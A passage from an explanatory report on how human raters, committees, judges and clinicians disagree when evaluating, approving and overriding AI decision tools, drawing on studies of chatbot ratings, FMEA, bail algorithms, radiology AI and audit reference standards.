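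A rule fixed in advance prevents an assessor from choosing the most convenient figure, but it does not make the figure sound. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that their review changed none of its conclusions, but one person approving a system may accept that assurance while another may want a second evaluator.

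### Rating sample outputs

Accuracy figures are little help in judging a chatbot that talks to distressed people, so a committee may ask experts to read a sample of its replies. Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested how much such experts agree in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). They invented messages from users with problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders, varying how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 replies.

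Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. A shared rubric described each score in words. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Jafari and colleagues then calculated intraclass correlations (ICCs) for each factor.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
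|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Jafari and colleagues use a scale on which a value below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.60 is good. Every figure for a single psychiatrist is poor, and even the averages of three are all below 0.60. The two reviewers who used PROBAST agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.78, but the statistics are not directly comparable and the tasks differed. The reviewers answered set questions about published studies, while the psychiatrists had to imagine how a stranger would react to a message.

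The psychiatrists differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI system. On a five-point scale, Rater A's scores averaged 3.82 and Rater C's averaged 2.13. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. If a hospital required at least a 3, its decision would have depended on which psychiatrist it asked, because Rater A would have passed every reply and Rater C would have failed at least 92% of them.

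Interviews after the ratings explained much of this disagreement. Rater C gave a high score only when the chatbot explicitly told the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A also gave high scores to replies that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The raters also had different overall priorities. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to any that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help, since a safe but cold answer might drive them away. Rater C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, which the chatbot mostly could not know.

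Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training would not have helped, because agreement would require someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The argument is persuasive for empathy, where Raters A and C differed by 1.24 points and no simple rule would close the gap. It is less persuasive for boundaries, because much of that disagreement is about whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI, which a hospital can settle by policy. Raters would then only have to check for the statement, and they would probably agree on which replies complied, even if they might dislike the policy.

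Disagreement was also greater where mistakes could be most dangerous. Jafari and colleagues measured it by the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested subjects, though the figure in their table for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is only 0.14 of a point, and the psychiatrists disagreed considerably on every subject.

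The harm scores are hard to interpret because the method section describes 5 as the best score on every factor, while the results section treats high scores for severity and likelihood of harm as signs of greater danger. The results section therefore concludes that Rater C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the replies as more harmful and less helpful than the other raters did. If 5 was the best score for harm too, Rater C found the replies safer than the others did, and was strict about boundaries and empathy but not about harm. Anyone who reuses the rubric should make sure that all the raters know which end of each scale is bad.

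The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm also had a correlation of 0.91, so they barely distinguished between the two. A committee that sees eight scores per reply may think it has eight separate pieces of information when it has fewer.

The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it can't show whether Rater C's views reflect a school of psychiatry or are individual. The users were invented, and the psychiatrists saw a single reply to each message instead of a conversation. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement was occasion noise. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement can happen and ask for replication with other panels. Disagreement also varied by model. On boundaries, it was 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4, so a panel that has agreed well about one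 chatbot may not agree about the next.

Differences between raters matter less when the goal is to decide which of two sources gives better answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 replies from an AI system with 144 from clinicians to the same questions. Three of six diabetes specialists rated each reply without being told its source. The AI system averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. A harsh rater marks down both sources, and the analysis accounted for differences in harshness, so level noise largely cancels out of the comparison. The specialists may still have disagreed about individual replies. A shared preference, such as one for longer answers, could also have biased the result, although length did not explain the difference in an adjusted analysis.

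A hospital could therefore ask its raters to score the chatbot's replies and those its staff already send, mixed in random order. That would help show whether the chatbot is an improvement. Deciding whether it is safe enough still requires a pass mark, and differences between raters fully affect whether the chatbot meets it.

### Listing what could go wrong

Before approving a system, a committee also tries to foresee how it could fail. A common method in hospitals is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which came from the aerospace and car industries. A team from different professions maps a process step by step and lists the failures that could occur at each step. The team gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe its effects would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the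 team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the comparison. Each team found about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The teams disagreed on the five most important failures. One team made 26 recommendations and the other 39, with nine in common. If the trust had commissioned only one analysis, as organisations normally do, it would not have known how much the results depended on the choice of team.

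This comparison involved only two teams, so another pair might have agreed more closely. The follow-up study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), found a more worrying problem when it compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The most common type of incident, with seven reports, was a patient not receiving a dose they should have had, and neither team had listed it. The teams also tended to score severity and probability much higher than the people who had reported similar incidents did. Staff do not report everything, so the incident record is an imperfect check on probability, but it did show that both teams had missed a hazard.

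An AI committee can make the same mistake. A team listing hazards for StrokeViewer might think at length about missed blockages but never mention that a doctor may not open the web page with the results, which was common in Nijmegen.

Multiplying the scores makes disagreement worse. If one person scores a failure 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and a colleague scores it 6 on all three, their risk priority numbers are 125 and 216, so the colleague's is 73% higher. Different risks can also have the same number. Shebl and colleagues give the example of a failure with a severity of 3 and a probability of 8, and another with a severity of 8 and a probability of 3. Both come to 192 if each has a detectability of 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the less severe failure but only 24 to the more severe one. The product has no clear meaning because the scales only rank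 failures, and a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4.

How a team combines its members' scores matters too. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that members' scores varied considerably, and that combining them mathematically could rank the failures differently from combining them through group discussion. They lean towards discussion because it brings out people's reasons. It would be sensible for members to write down their scores first, so that the team has a record of their disagreement before the discussion changes anyone's mind.

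Expert lists of AI hazards also differ from the record of incidents. OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks the ten most important security risks in applications that use language models. For the 2026 edition, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the practitioners' ranking with one derived from 6,639 incidents in public databases. Agreement was weak, with a kappa of about 0.20 and a 90% interval that included zero.

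The practitioners may still be right, because public databases miss many incidents. Lambros and Wilson also used language models to sort the recorded incidents into categories, with mixed success. Only 13% of the incidents assigned to one category belonged there. The published ranking gives the expert vote a weight of three-quarters and the incidents a quarter. Those weights are a judgement, and others could produce a different list. A hospital can use such a ranking to find hazards its own team has overlooked, even if it does not adopt the order.

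### Choosing a threshold

Approvers who accept the same evidence and list of hazards can still want different settings. Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that flags patients who may have a certain disease. Of 10,000 patients, 200 have it. The supplier offers two thresholds.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 160 | 120 | 40 more with A |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 80 | 40 fewer with A |
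| False alarms | 980 | 392 | 588 more with A |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 14% | 23% | |

Setting A finds 40 more ill patients at the price of 588 more false alarms:

cost of each extra case found = (980 − 392) / (160 − 120) = 14.7 false alarms

One approver would accept up to 10 false alarms to find one more ill patient, and another would accept up to 20. Both have read the table correctly, but the first votes for Setting B and the second for Setting A. If they discuss whether a sensitivity of 60% is "good enough", they may never find out that they disagree about how many false alarms to accept for each additional ill patient found.

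The average number of false alarms per case found can also mislead approvers. Setting A produces 980 false alarms for 160 cases, or 6.1 per case, which seems to be within the first approver's limit of 10. But Setting B would have found 120 of those cases at 3.3 false alarms each. The relevant figure is the 14.7 additional false alarms for each of the 40 cases that only Setting A finds, which is above the limit.

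If a committee values finding one case as much as avoiding w false alarms, it can score each setting:

score = w × ill patients found − false alarms

With w at 10, Setting B is better, scoring 808 to Setting A's 620. With w at 20, Setting A is better, scoring 2,220 to Setting B's 2,008. The two settings tie when w is 14.7. When w is below about 3.3, both settings have negative scores, and the committee should reject the tool if the alternative is having no tool.

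| Most false alarms the committee would accept per extra case | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3.3 | Neither setting |
| 3.3 to 14.7 | Setting B |
| More than 14.7 | Setting A |

The committee can make the difference explicit by agreeing on an acceptable trade-off between false alarms and late diagnoses before it sees the results. A member who has already seen them can pick whichever number justifies the setting they prefer. Each member writes down a number. Members who wrote 5 and 12 do not have to settle their difference, because both numbers lead to Setting B. Members who wrote 10 and 20 do, and they can discuss what a false alarm involves for the patient, how much staff time it takes, and what happens to someone whose disease the hospital finds late. If they settle on 12, the choice is Setting B regardless of which members attend.

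Committees may still disagree under this procedure, and a different one could settle on 20. But the hospital has the argument once, in terms that let patients and ward staff take part, instead of repeating it implicitly at every approval. The case for the procedure rests on arithmetic, and only a trial could show whether committees that use it reach more consistent decisions.

A cap on the number of alarms, such as the London breast screening team's limit on extra recalls, protects the clinic from more work than it can handle. It does not limit the cost of finding each extra case, so a hospital may also need a separate limit on that cost.

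The figure of 14.7 is also an estimate. If it comes from a test that included 200 ill patients, the number of extra cases could plausibly be from 29 to 51, which gives between about 12 and 20 false alarms per extra case. A committee with a limit of 8 can choose Setting B with some confidence. The data do not settle the choice for a committee with a limit of 15, and its members should give little weight to the estimate being just below their limit.

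### Making the decision with local evidence

The number of false alarms for each extra case found depends on how common the disease is. In a hospital where only 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, the same tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 80 cases with 990 false alarms at Setting A, and 60 cases with 396 at Setting B. Setting A would therefore add 29.7 false alarms for each extra case, twice as many as in the first hospital. A committee that accepts at most 20 false alarms per extra case should choose Setting A in the first hospital and Setting B in the second. Two hospitals that want to treat patients consistently should therefore agree on this limit, even if it leads them to use different thresholds.

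To approve a system and choose its settings, a hospital needs data on its own patients, but many have made these decisions without it. In a study that the University of Minnesota School of Public Health announced in January 2025, Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 American hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their electronic health record supplier. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have made these checks if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

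The survey relied on hospitals' own reports, and practice may have changed since 2023. It did not examine whether hospitals with local data made different decisions. Those hospitals could at least discover problems that others could not, as the London services did when they found an unsuitable threshold during shadow running, before it could affect patients.

A noise audit would miss variation caused by differences in the evidence committees have, because everyone in an audit gets the same case file. Two committees that would make the same decision from the same evidence might still approve different settings for similar patients, because only one could afford to test the tool. A hospital that cannot run its own test can still compare its disease rate with the rate in the supplier's study and recalculate the cost of each extra case. This takes a few minutes but assumes that the tool's sensitivity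 and specificity are the same in both places, which only a local test can confirm.

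## Accepting or overriding the system's output

Once a committee has approved an AI tool, each user decides case by case whether to act on its output. Some users accept nearly all of it, while others override most of it. Researchers have measured these differences among doctors, judges and passport officers, and tried to work out whose overrides improve decisions.

### What AI did for 140 radiologists

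*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a patient had each of 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung. With AI assistance, they could see the system's estimates.

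In one group, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, 30 with AI and 30 without. None of them saw a case twice, so memory of an earlier reading could not affect the results. Another 33 radiologists read each of their 60 cases four times: with and without AI, and with and without the patient's clinical history. This let the researchers compare each radiologist's readings of the same X-ray, although the radiologists may have remembered X-rays they had already read.

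Yu and colleagues scored each estimate by its distance from a reference probability and defined the effect of AI on a radiologist as

effect = average error without AI − average error with AI

Over all 15 findings, AI's effects on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 to +1.440 points on the 100-point scale, where a positive number means that AI helped. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ran from about 6.1 to 14.2 points, so a change of one point could noticeably alter how a radiologist compared with colleagues. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from −8.9 to +5.6 points.

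Some of that range is luck, because each radiologist read a limited number of cases. The researchers therefore pulled each person's result towards the average to allow for measurement error. After this adjustment, the half with the better results gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36. Dividing people by their results always produces a gap, but the adjustment would have closed most of it if chance were the only cause. The average effect was close to zero, so a hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the tool made no difference to anybody.

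Yu and colleagues tried to predict how much AI would help 136 of the radiologists, based on their years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. The radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.070 points, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.091. Each figure has a margin of about 0.3 points either way, so a modest link could still exist, but a manager could not use these predictions to choose users.

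### Why the weakest readers seemed to gain most

Yu and colleagues found no link between radiologists' skill without AI and their benefit from using it when they measured the two on separate cases. In a simple analysis of the same data, without that separation, radiologists appeared to gain an extra 0.36 points from AI for each extra point of error without it.

Suppose two equally skilled radiologists have a true average error of 10 points, and an AI tool has no effect on either. By luck, one has an average error of 8 on the unaided cases and the other has 12. With AI, both average 10. The tool appears to have harmed the seemingly better radiologist by 2 points and helped the other by 2, because luck in the unaided score affects both the measure of skill and the baseline for measuring benefit.

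In symbols, let u be a radiologist's true error without AI and t the true benefit. Let e be the luck in the unaided cases and f the luck in the assisted ones. The measured error without AI is u + e, and the measured benefit is t + e − f. Both contain e. Even if t has nothing to do with u, a regression of benefit on unaided error will have a slope of

Var(e) / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

which is above zero whenever luck plays any part. Yu and colleagues avoided this by using one set of unaided cases to measure skill and a different set as the baseline for benefit, so that the two measurements no longer shared the same luck. They also corrected for the opposite problem, which is that an imprecise measure of skill makes a real link look weaker. The remaining slope was not statistically different from zero. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally stayed more accurate with it.

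If a hospital gives a tool to the staff who did worst in last year's audit, it can easily credit the tool with too much of their improvement. Some of them were unlucky that year and would have improved anyway.

The accuracy of the AI's estimate mattered much more than anything the researchers knew about the radiologist. When the AI was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.68 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 16.8 points (95% interval 9.4 to 24.3), although this group had only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the accurate one. Overestimates were more harmful than underestimates. An AI estimate 20 to 40 points too high increased radiologists' errors by 2.9 points, while one 20 to 40 points too low reduced them by 2.7. These comparisons involve different patients and findings, and Yu and colleagues warn against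 reading them as an account of how radiologists think. The comparisons do suggest that radiologists often failed to recognise bad advice.

The experiment used past cases and a system that gave only probabilities, so a newer tool that marks the suspicious area might affect people differently. It also showed everyone the AI's estimates, whereas many doctors in the Nijmegen trial rarely opened the results. Since nothing predicted who would benefit, Yu and colleagues advise testing each radiologist's response on cases like those the hospital sees. Such a test would probably need many more than 60 cases per person, because most of the effects were small.

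### Judges who override a bail algorithm

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence before trial, and a judge decides whether to release the person. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 judges who handled 37,855 such cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

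A judge may override the algorithm because she predicts risk differently or because she prefers to release more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues isolated the first reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides improved accuracy if fewer of the defendants she released would miss court or be arrested than in the algorithm's group.

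Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated misconduct rates by comparing judges. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone below that score. Repeating this for a series of scores gave them an estimated misconduct rate for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

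The conclusions depend heavily on this step. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and assumed first the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Using the random assignment, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 points on average. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though the standard error of that figure is 14 points. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same split between 90% and 10%.

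Judges who did well in the earlier half of their cases tended to do well in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that result is only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested several characteristics.

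The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who seemed similar, but they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

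Angelova and colleagues found that 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. This weighting addresses the possibility that the judges who did worse might have been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violent crime even if more people missed court. The law in this city also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes their overrides unusually easy to score.

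### When an override serves another goal

Sentencing is different because a judge may consider how much a person deserves punishment as well as how likely they are to reoffend. In Virginia, a tool recommends some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to jail or prison, such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the strictest judges granted an alternative to around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient to almost 70%. Kentucky's bail judges varied even more. State law made release without a cash bond the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, yet some judges granted it to more than 70% of them and others to almost none. The median judge granted it to 37%.

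The judges themselves account for only part of these spreads, because judges in different counties see different cases and some lack treatment programmes or other alternatives to jail.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a later study of Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) calculated that judges followed 44% of the tool's recommendations for an alternative sentence. The recommendations did influence judges, as offenders who scored just low enough to receive one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it. But the researchers found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

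Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's risk score, while five or more previous adult jail or prison terms added only nine. But judges treated youth as a reason for leniency. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive an alternative sentence than older offenders with the same risk score and recommended sentence under the guidelines. An analyst who scored these overrides only on reoffending would count many as mistakes, although the judges were applying a long-standing view that young people are less culpable.

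Some judges saw no use for the tool. In a statewide survey, 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience, and one judge said in an interview, "I also don't go to psychics."

Uneven use of a tool can also harm particular groups. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) found that advice to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. But judges differed in how closely they followed the advice, and the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities in Virginia, but among the half of judges who responded most to the tool, sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. An organisation that compares override rates between users should therefore also check whether each user's rate differs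 between the groups affected by the decisions.

### Catching errors in child welfare and passport checks

Overrides are most valuable when the system has made a mistake that a person can see. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, who used a tool that scored the risk to the children in each call. Some time after introducing the tool, the county discovered that a technical fault had caused some of the tool's inputs to be miscalculated, so workers had been seeing wrong scores. In many of these cases, the workers had appropriately overridden the tool.

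They could do so partly because they had access to better information. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the fault affected inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services, and the workers could look up the correct records. They also sent some calls with low scores for investigation based on their own experience and outside information. The finding is about the workers as a group, so it does not show whether a few careful people caught most of the errors. It does suggest that any organisation could check whether its users can see the facts behind a score.

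Passport officers use face-recognition software that compares an applicant's photograph with a database and lists the closest matches. The officer then decides whether any of them is the same person. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested students, passport officers who used the software every day and specialist facial examiners on this task. The officers did no better than the students. Identity Week's *Study finds super recognisers work better with face recognition tools* reports that both groups were wrong about half the time, while the examiners did 20 percentage points better. The examiners had extensive training and experience, but they may also have had more natural ability, and a comparison of existing groups cannot separate these effects.

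An earlier study by White and Kemp (2014) found wide differences in accuracy among passport officers working without software. The officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs when they compared each photograph with the person in front of them. Some officers were very accurate, but neither time in the job nor training explained which ones. The researchers therefore recommended that passport offices pay more attention to whom they select. Length of service did not explain the differences among radiologists or bail judges either, so an organisation that lets its most senior staff override a system has little reason to expect better overrides.

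### What an override rate can measure

Many systems record how often each user overrides them, but this rate alone is not enough for a manager to judge a user's performance. It does not show that someone who never overrides is inattentive or that someone who often does is stubborn. In the following invented example, two doctors each receive 1,000 yes-or-no outputs from a tool that is wrong 100 times.

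| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | 80 | 10 |
| Right outputs overridden (of 900) | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 96% | 82% |

Accepting every output would have given 90% correct decisions. Doctor A improves on that by correcting 80 errors and introducing 20. Doctor B overrides one output in ten regardless of whether it is right, which is no better than choosing at random, and corrects 10 errors while introducing 90. A hospital needs to know the figures in the first two rows of the table, and the override rate is just their total divided by 1,000.

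The bail study is a real example of this, since a judge's override rate did not predict how well the judge did against the algorithm. Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

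A single override rate also combines two very different actions. The bail judges rejected 18% of the system's advice overall, but they rejected advice to detain more than four times as often as advice to release. A hospital should likewise count dismissed alerts separately from cases in which the doctor saw a problem the tool had missed.

The hardest part of judging these decisions is finding out which outputs were right. If a doctor dismisses an alert and sends the patient home, there may be no further test. Similarly, no one learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The hospital can follow up random samples of dismissed and accepted alerts. Otherwise, it will mostly hear about dismissed alerts that ended badly, which makes overriding look worse than it is.

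A large gap between doctors who receive similar alerts is worth investigating, but the hospital should find the cause before deciding which doctor to correct.

### Whether AI makes decisions more consistent

If everyone sees the same recommendation, their decisions should move closer together. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, tested this with doctors who treat cancer with radiation. Their software, ARCliDS, recommends how to adjust a patient's dose partway through treatment. Nine doctors chose doses for eight past lung cancer patients, and eight doctors chose doses for nine past liver cancer patients. Each doctor first chose a dose unaided, then chose again after seeing the software's recommendation and its predictions of tumour control and side effects at different doses.

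| Patients | ICC without AI (95% interval) | ICC with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.102 (−0.003 to 0.426) | 0.201 (0.039 to 0.584) |
| Liver cancer | 0.117 (0.004 to 0.427) | 0.195 (0.045 to 0.537) |

These intraclass correlations (ICCs) are for a single doctor's decision and take account of differences in level. Both values rose with AI, and Niraula and colleagues conclude that AI can reduce variability between doctors. But even with AI, only about a fifth of the variance in doses reflected real differences between patients. The intervals are very wide, and the researchers tested whether each ICC was above zero, not whether the increase could be due to chance. No comparison group reconsidered its doses without seeing the AI, so reconsidering alone may account for some of the change.

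An ICC depends partly on how much the cases vary, so it can also rise when doctors' doses for the same patient get no closer together. If the software led every doctor to vary the dose more from patient to patient, raising the variance between patients from 1 to 2.25 while all the other variance stayed at 9, the ICC would double from 0.10 to 0.20. Reporting the typical gap between two doctors' doses for the same patient, with and without AI, would show whether the doses had become closer.

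The doctors varied widely in how often they changed their doses after seeing the AI's advice. Across the lung cases, they changed 57% of doses overall, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 100%. For the liver cases, individual rates ranged from 22% to 67%. One of the two doctors who changed no lung doses said that several trials had shown no benefit from increasing the dose, but changed two liver doses. The other gave every lung recommendation the highest possible trust score and still changed none of the lung doses. Someone who saw only a log of changed decisions would conclude that both doctors had ignored the AI.

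Niraula and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors had agreed on better doses, because nobody knows how these patients would have done on different ones. They scored the changes using the software's own predictions of tumour control and side effects. This scoring is partly circular, since doctors who relied on a faulty prediction could appear to have improved. Even so, the results for lung cancer were mixed, as the mean score rose slightly while the median fell slightly.

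### Checking for agreement on the wrong answer

Greater agreement is not an improvement if everyone is following the same bad advice. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly on their own, and a tool is right in 90% of cases. With the tool, each doctor follows its output 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If they work independently, the results are as follows.

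| | Without AI | With AI, when it is right | With AI, when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors right | 64% | 92% | 3% |
| Both doctors wrong | 4% | 0.2% | 71% |
| Doctors disagree | 32% | 8% | 27% |

Overall, agreement rises from 68% to 90%, and each doctor's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. But the number of cases that both doctors get wrong also rises, from 40 to 72 in every 1,000. This matters wherever a second reader is there to catch the first one's mistakes, because the tool has made the doctors worse at checking each other. Even if the hospital sent every disagreement to a panel that always found the right answer, these shared errors would remain, because the panel would never see them.

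A hospital can look for this problem by having some doctors read a set of past cases with AI while others read the same cases without it. It needs a reference standard that does not depend on the tool, so that it can divide the cases by whether the AI was right or wrong. For each group of cases, it then counts how often two doctors were both right, both wrong or in disagreement. Percent agreement alone is not enough, because doctors who all reject a wrong output agree just as closely as doctors who all accept it.

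The readings without AI are essential because tools and doctors often make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If two unaided doctors make the same mistake in half of the cases that the tool gets wrong, only an increase above that rate can be due to the tool.

The main problem is finding enough AI errors. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 errors, and an agreement rate of 73% on those has a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 76 errors, or 760 randomly sampled cases. The hospital can instead add cases the tool is known to get wrong, as long as it does not add so many that the doctors notice and stop trusting the tool.

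## Reading audits and performance alarms

Staff periodically audit a sample of the outputs of a tool in use. Between audits, they monitor figures that don't require knowing the right answers, such as how often the tool flags a scan. Two people can look at the same number from either check and disagree about whether the tool has got worse.

### Whose reading counts as correct

When a radiologist's reading serves as the reference standard, the choice of radiologist can change the result. Villringer, Sokiranski and colleagues (2024), in *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow*, tested a program for detecting brain bleeds on CT scans of 255 patients from a German hospital. The first rater was a radiologist with 25 years of experience reading brain scans. Two specialists with 15 years of experience shared the work of the second rater. The raters read the scans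 independently, then each reread the ones they had disagreed on, and they still disagreed about ten patients.

| | First rater as reference | Second rater as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bleed | 31 | 33 |
| Bleeds the tool found | 29 | 28 |
| Bleeds the tool missed | 2 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 85% |
| False alarms | 8 | 9 |

The tool flagged the same 37 patients in both columns. A hospital that required 90% sensitivity would keep the tool if it used the first rater's readings but question it if it used the second's. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since it was 96% against one rater and 95% against the other. These figures were close because most patients had no bleed and everyone agreed about them.

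Even if the hospital combines the raters' readings, it still has to choose which bleeds to count. The tool's sensitivity would be at least 93% if the hospital counted only the 27 bleeds that both raters saw, but at most 86% if it counted all 37 that either rater saw.

The sample also included only 31 bleeds, so a sensitivity of 94% has a 95% interval from about 79% to 98%, which is wider than the gap between the raters. More patients would narrow that interval, but the gap would remain if the raters kept applying different standards.

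Panels of readers agree with each other more than individual readers do, but their agreement is still modest. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two groups of three radiologists read about 1,100 chest X-rays. For collapsed lungs, agreement between individual readers was 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement between the two panels was 0.51, whether each panel took a majority vote or settled its differences by adjudication. For fluid in the lungs, agreement was 0.23 between individuals, 0.30 between majority votes and 0.44 between adjudicated panels. Two hospitals that each used a panel of three to test the same tool could therefore report different accuracy.

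The choice of reference standard can also change which tool looks best. *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) tested programs that read police descriptions of road crashes and decide whether each crash happened at an intersection. Among five specialised programs, the one that best matched the coded fields in the crash reports (83%) agreed least often with a panel of four traffic experts (82%). A program that matched only 58% of the coded fields agreed with the experts 90% of the time. The experts judged 50 descriptions, so the gap between 82% and 90% is about four crashes. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how well the experts agreed with one another, so it is better evidence that the choice of reference matters than that either reference is right.

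### Judging the cases where the tool and the report differ

Reading every scan again is expensive, so auditors often read only those where the tool and the radiologist's report conflict. Someone then has to decide which was right and how much the mistake matters. The closest established practice is peer review, in which radiologists score each other's reports. In RADPEER, a scheme run by the American College of Radiology, a radiologist reading a new scan looks at the patient's earlier images and scores the earlier report.

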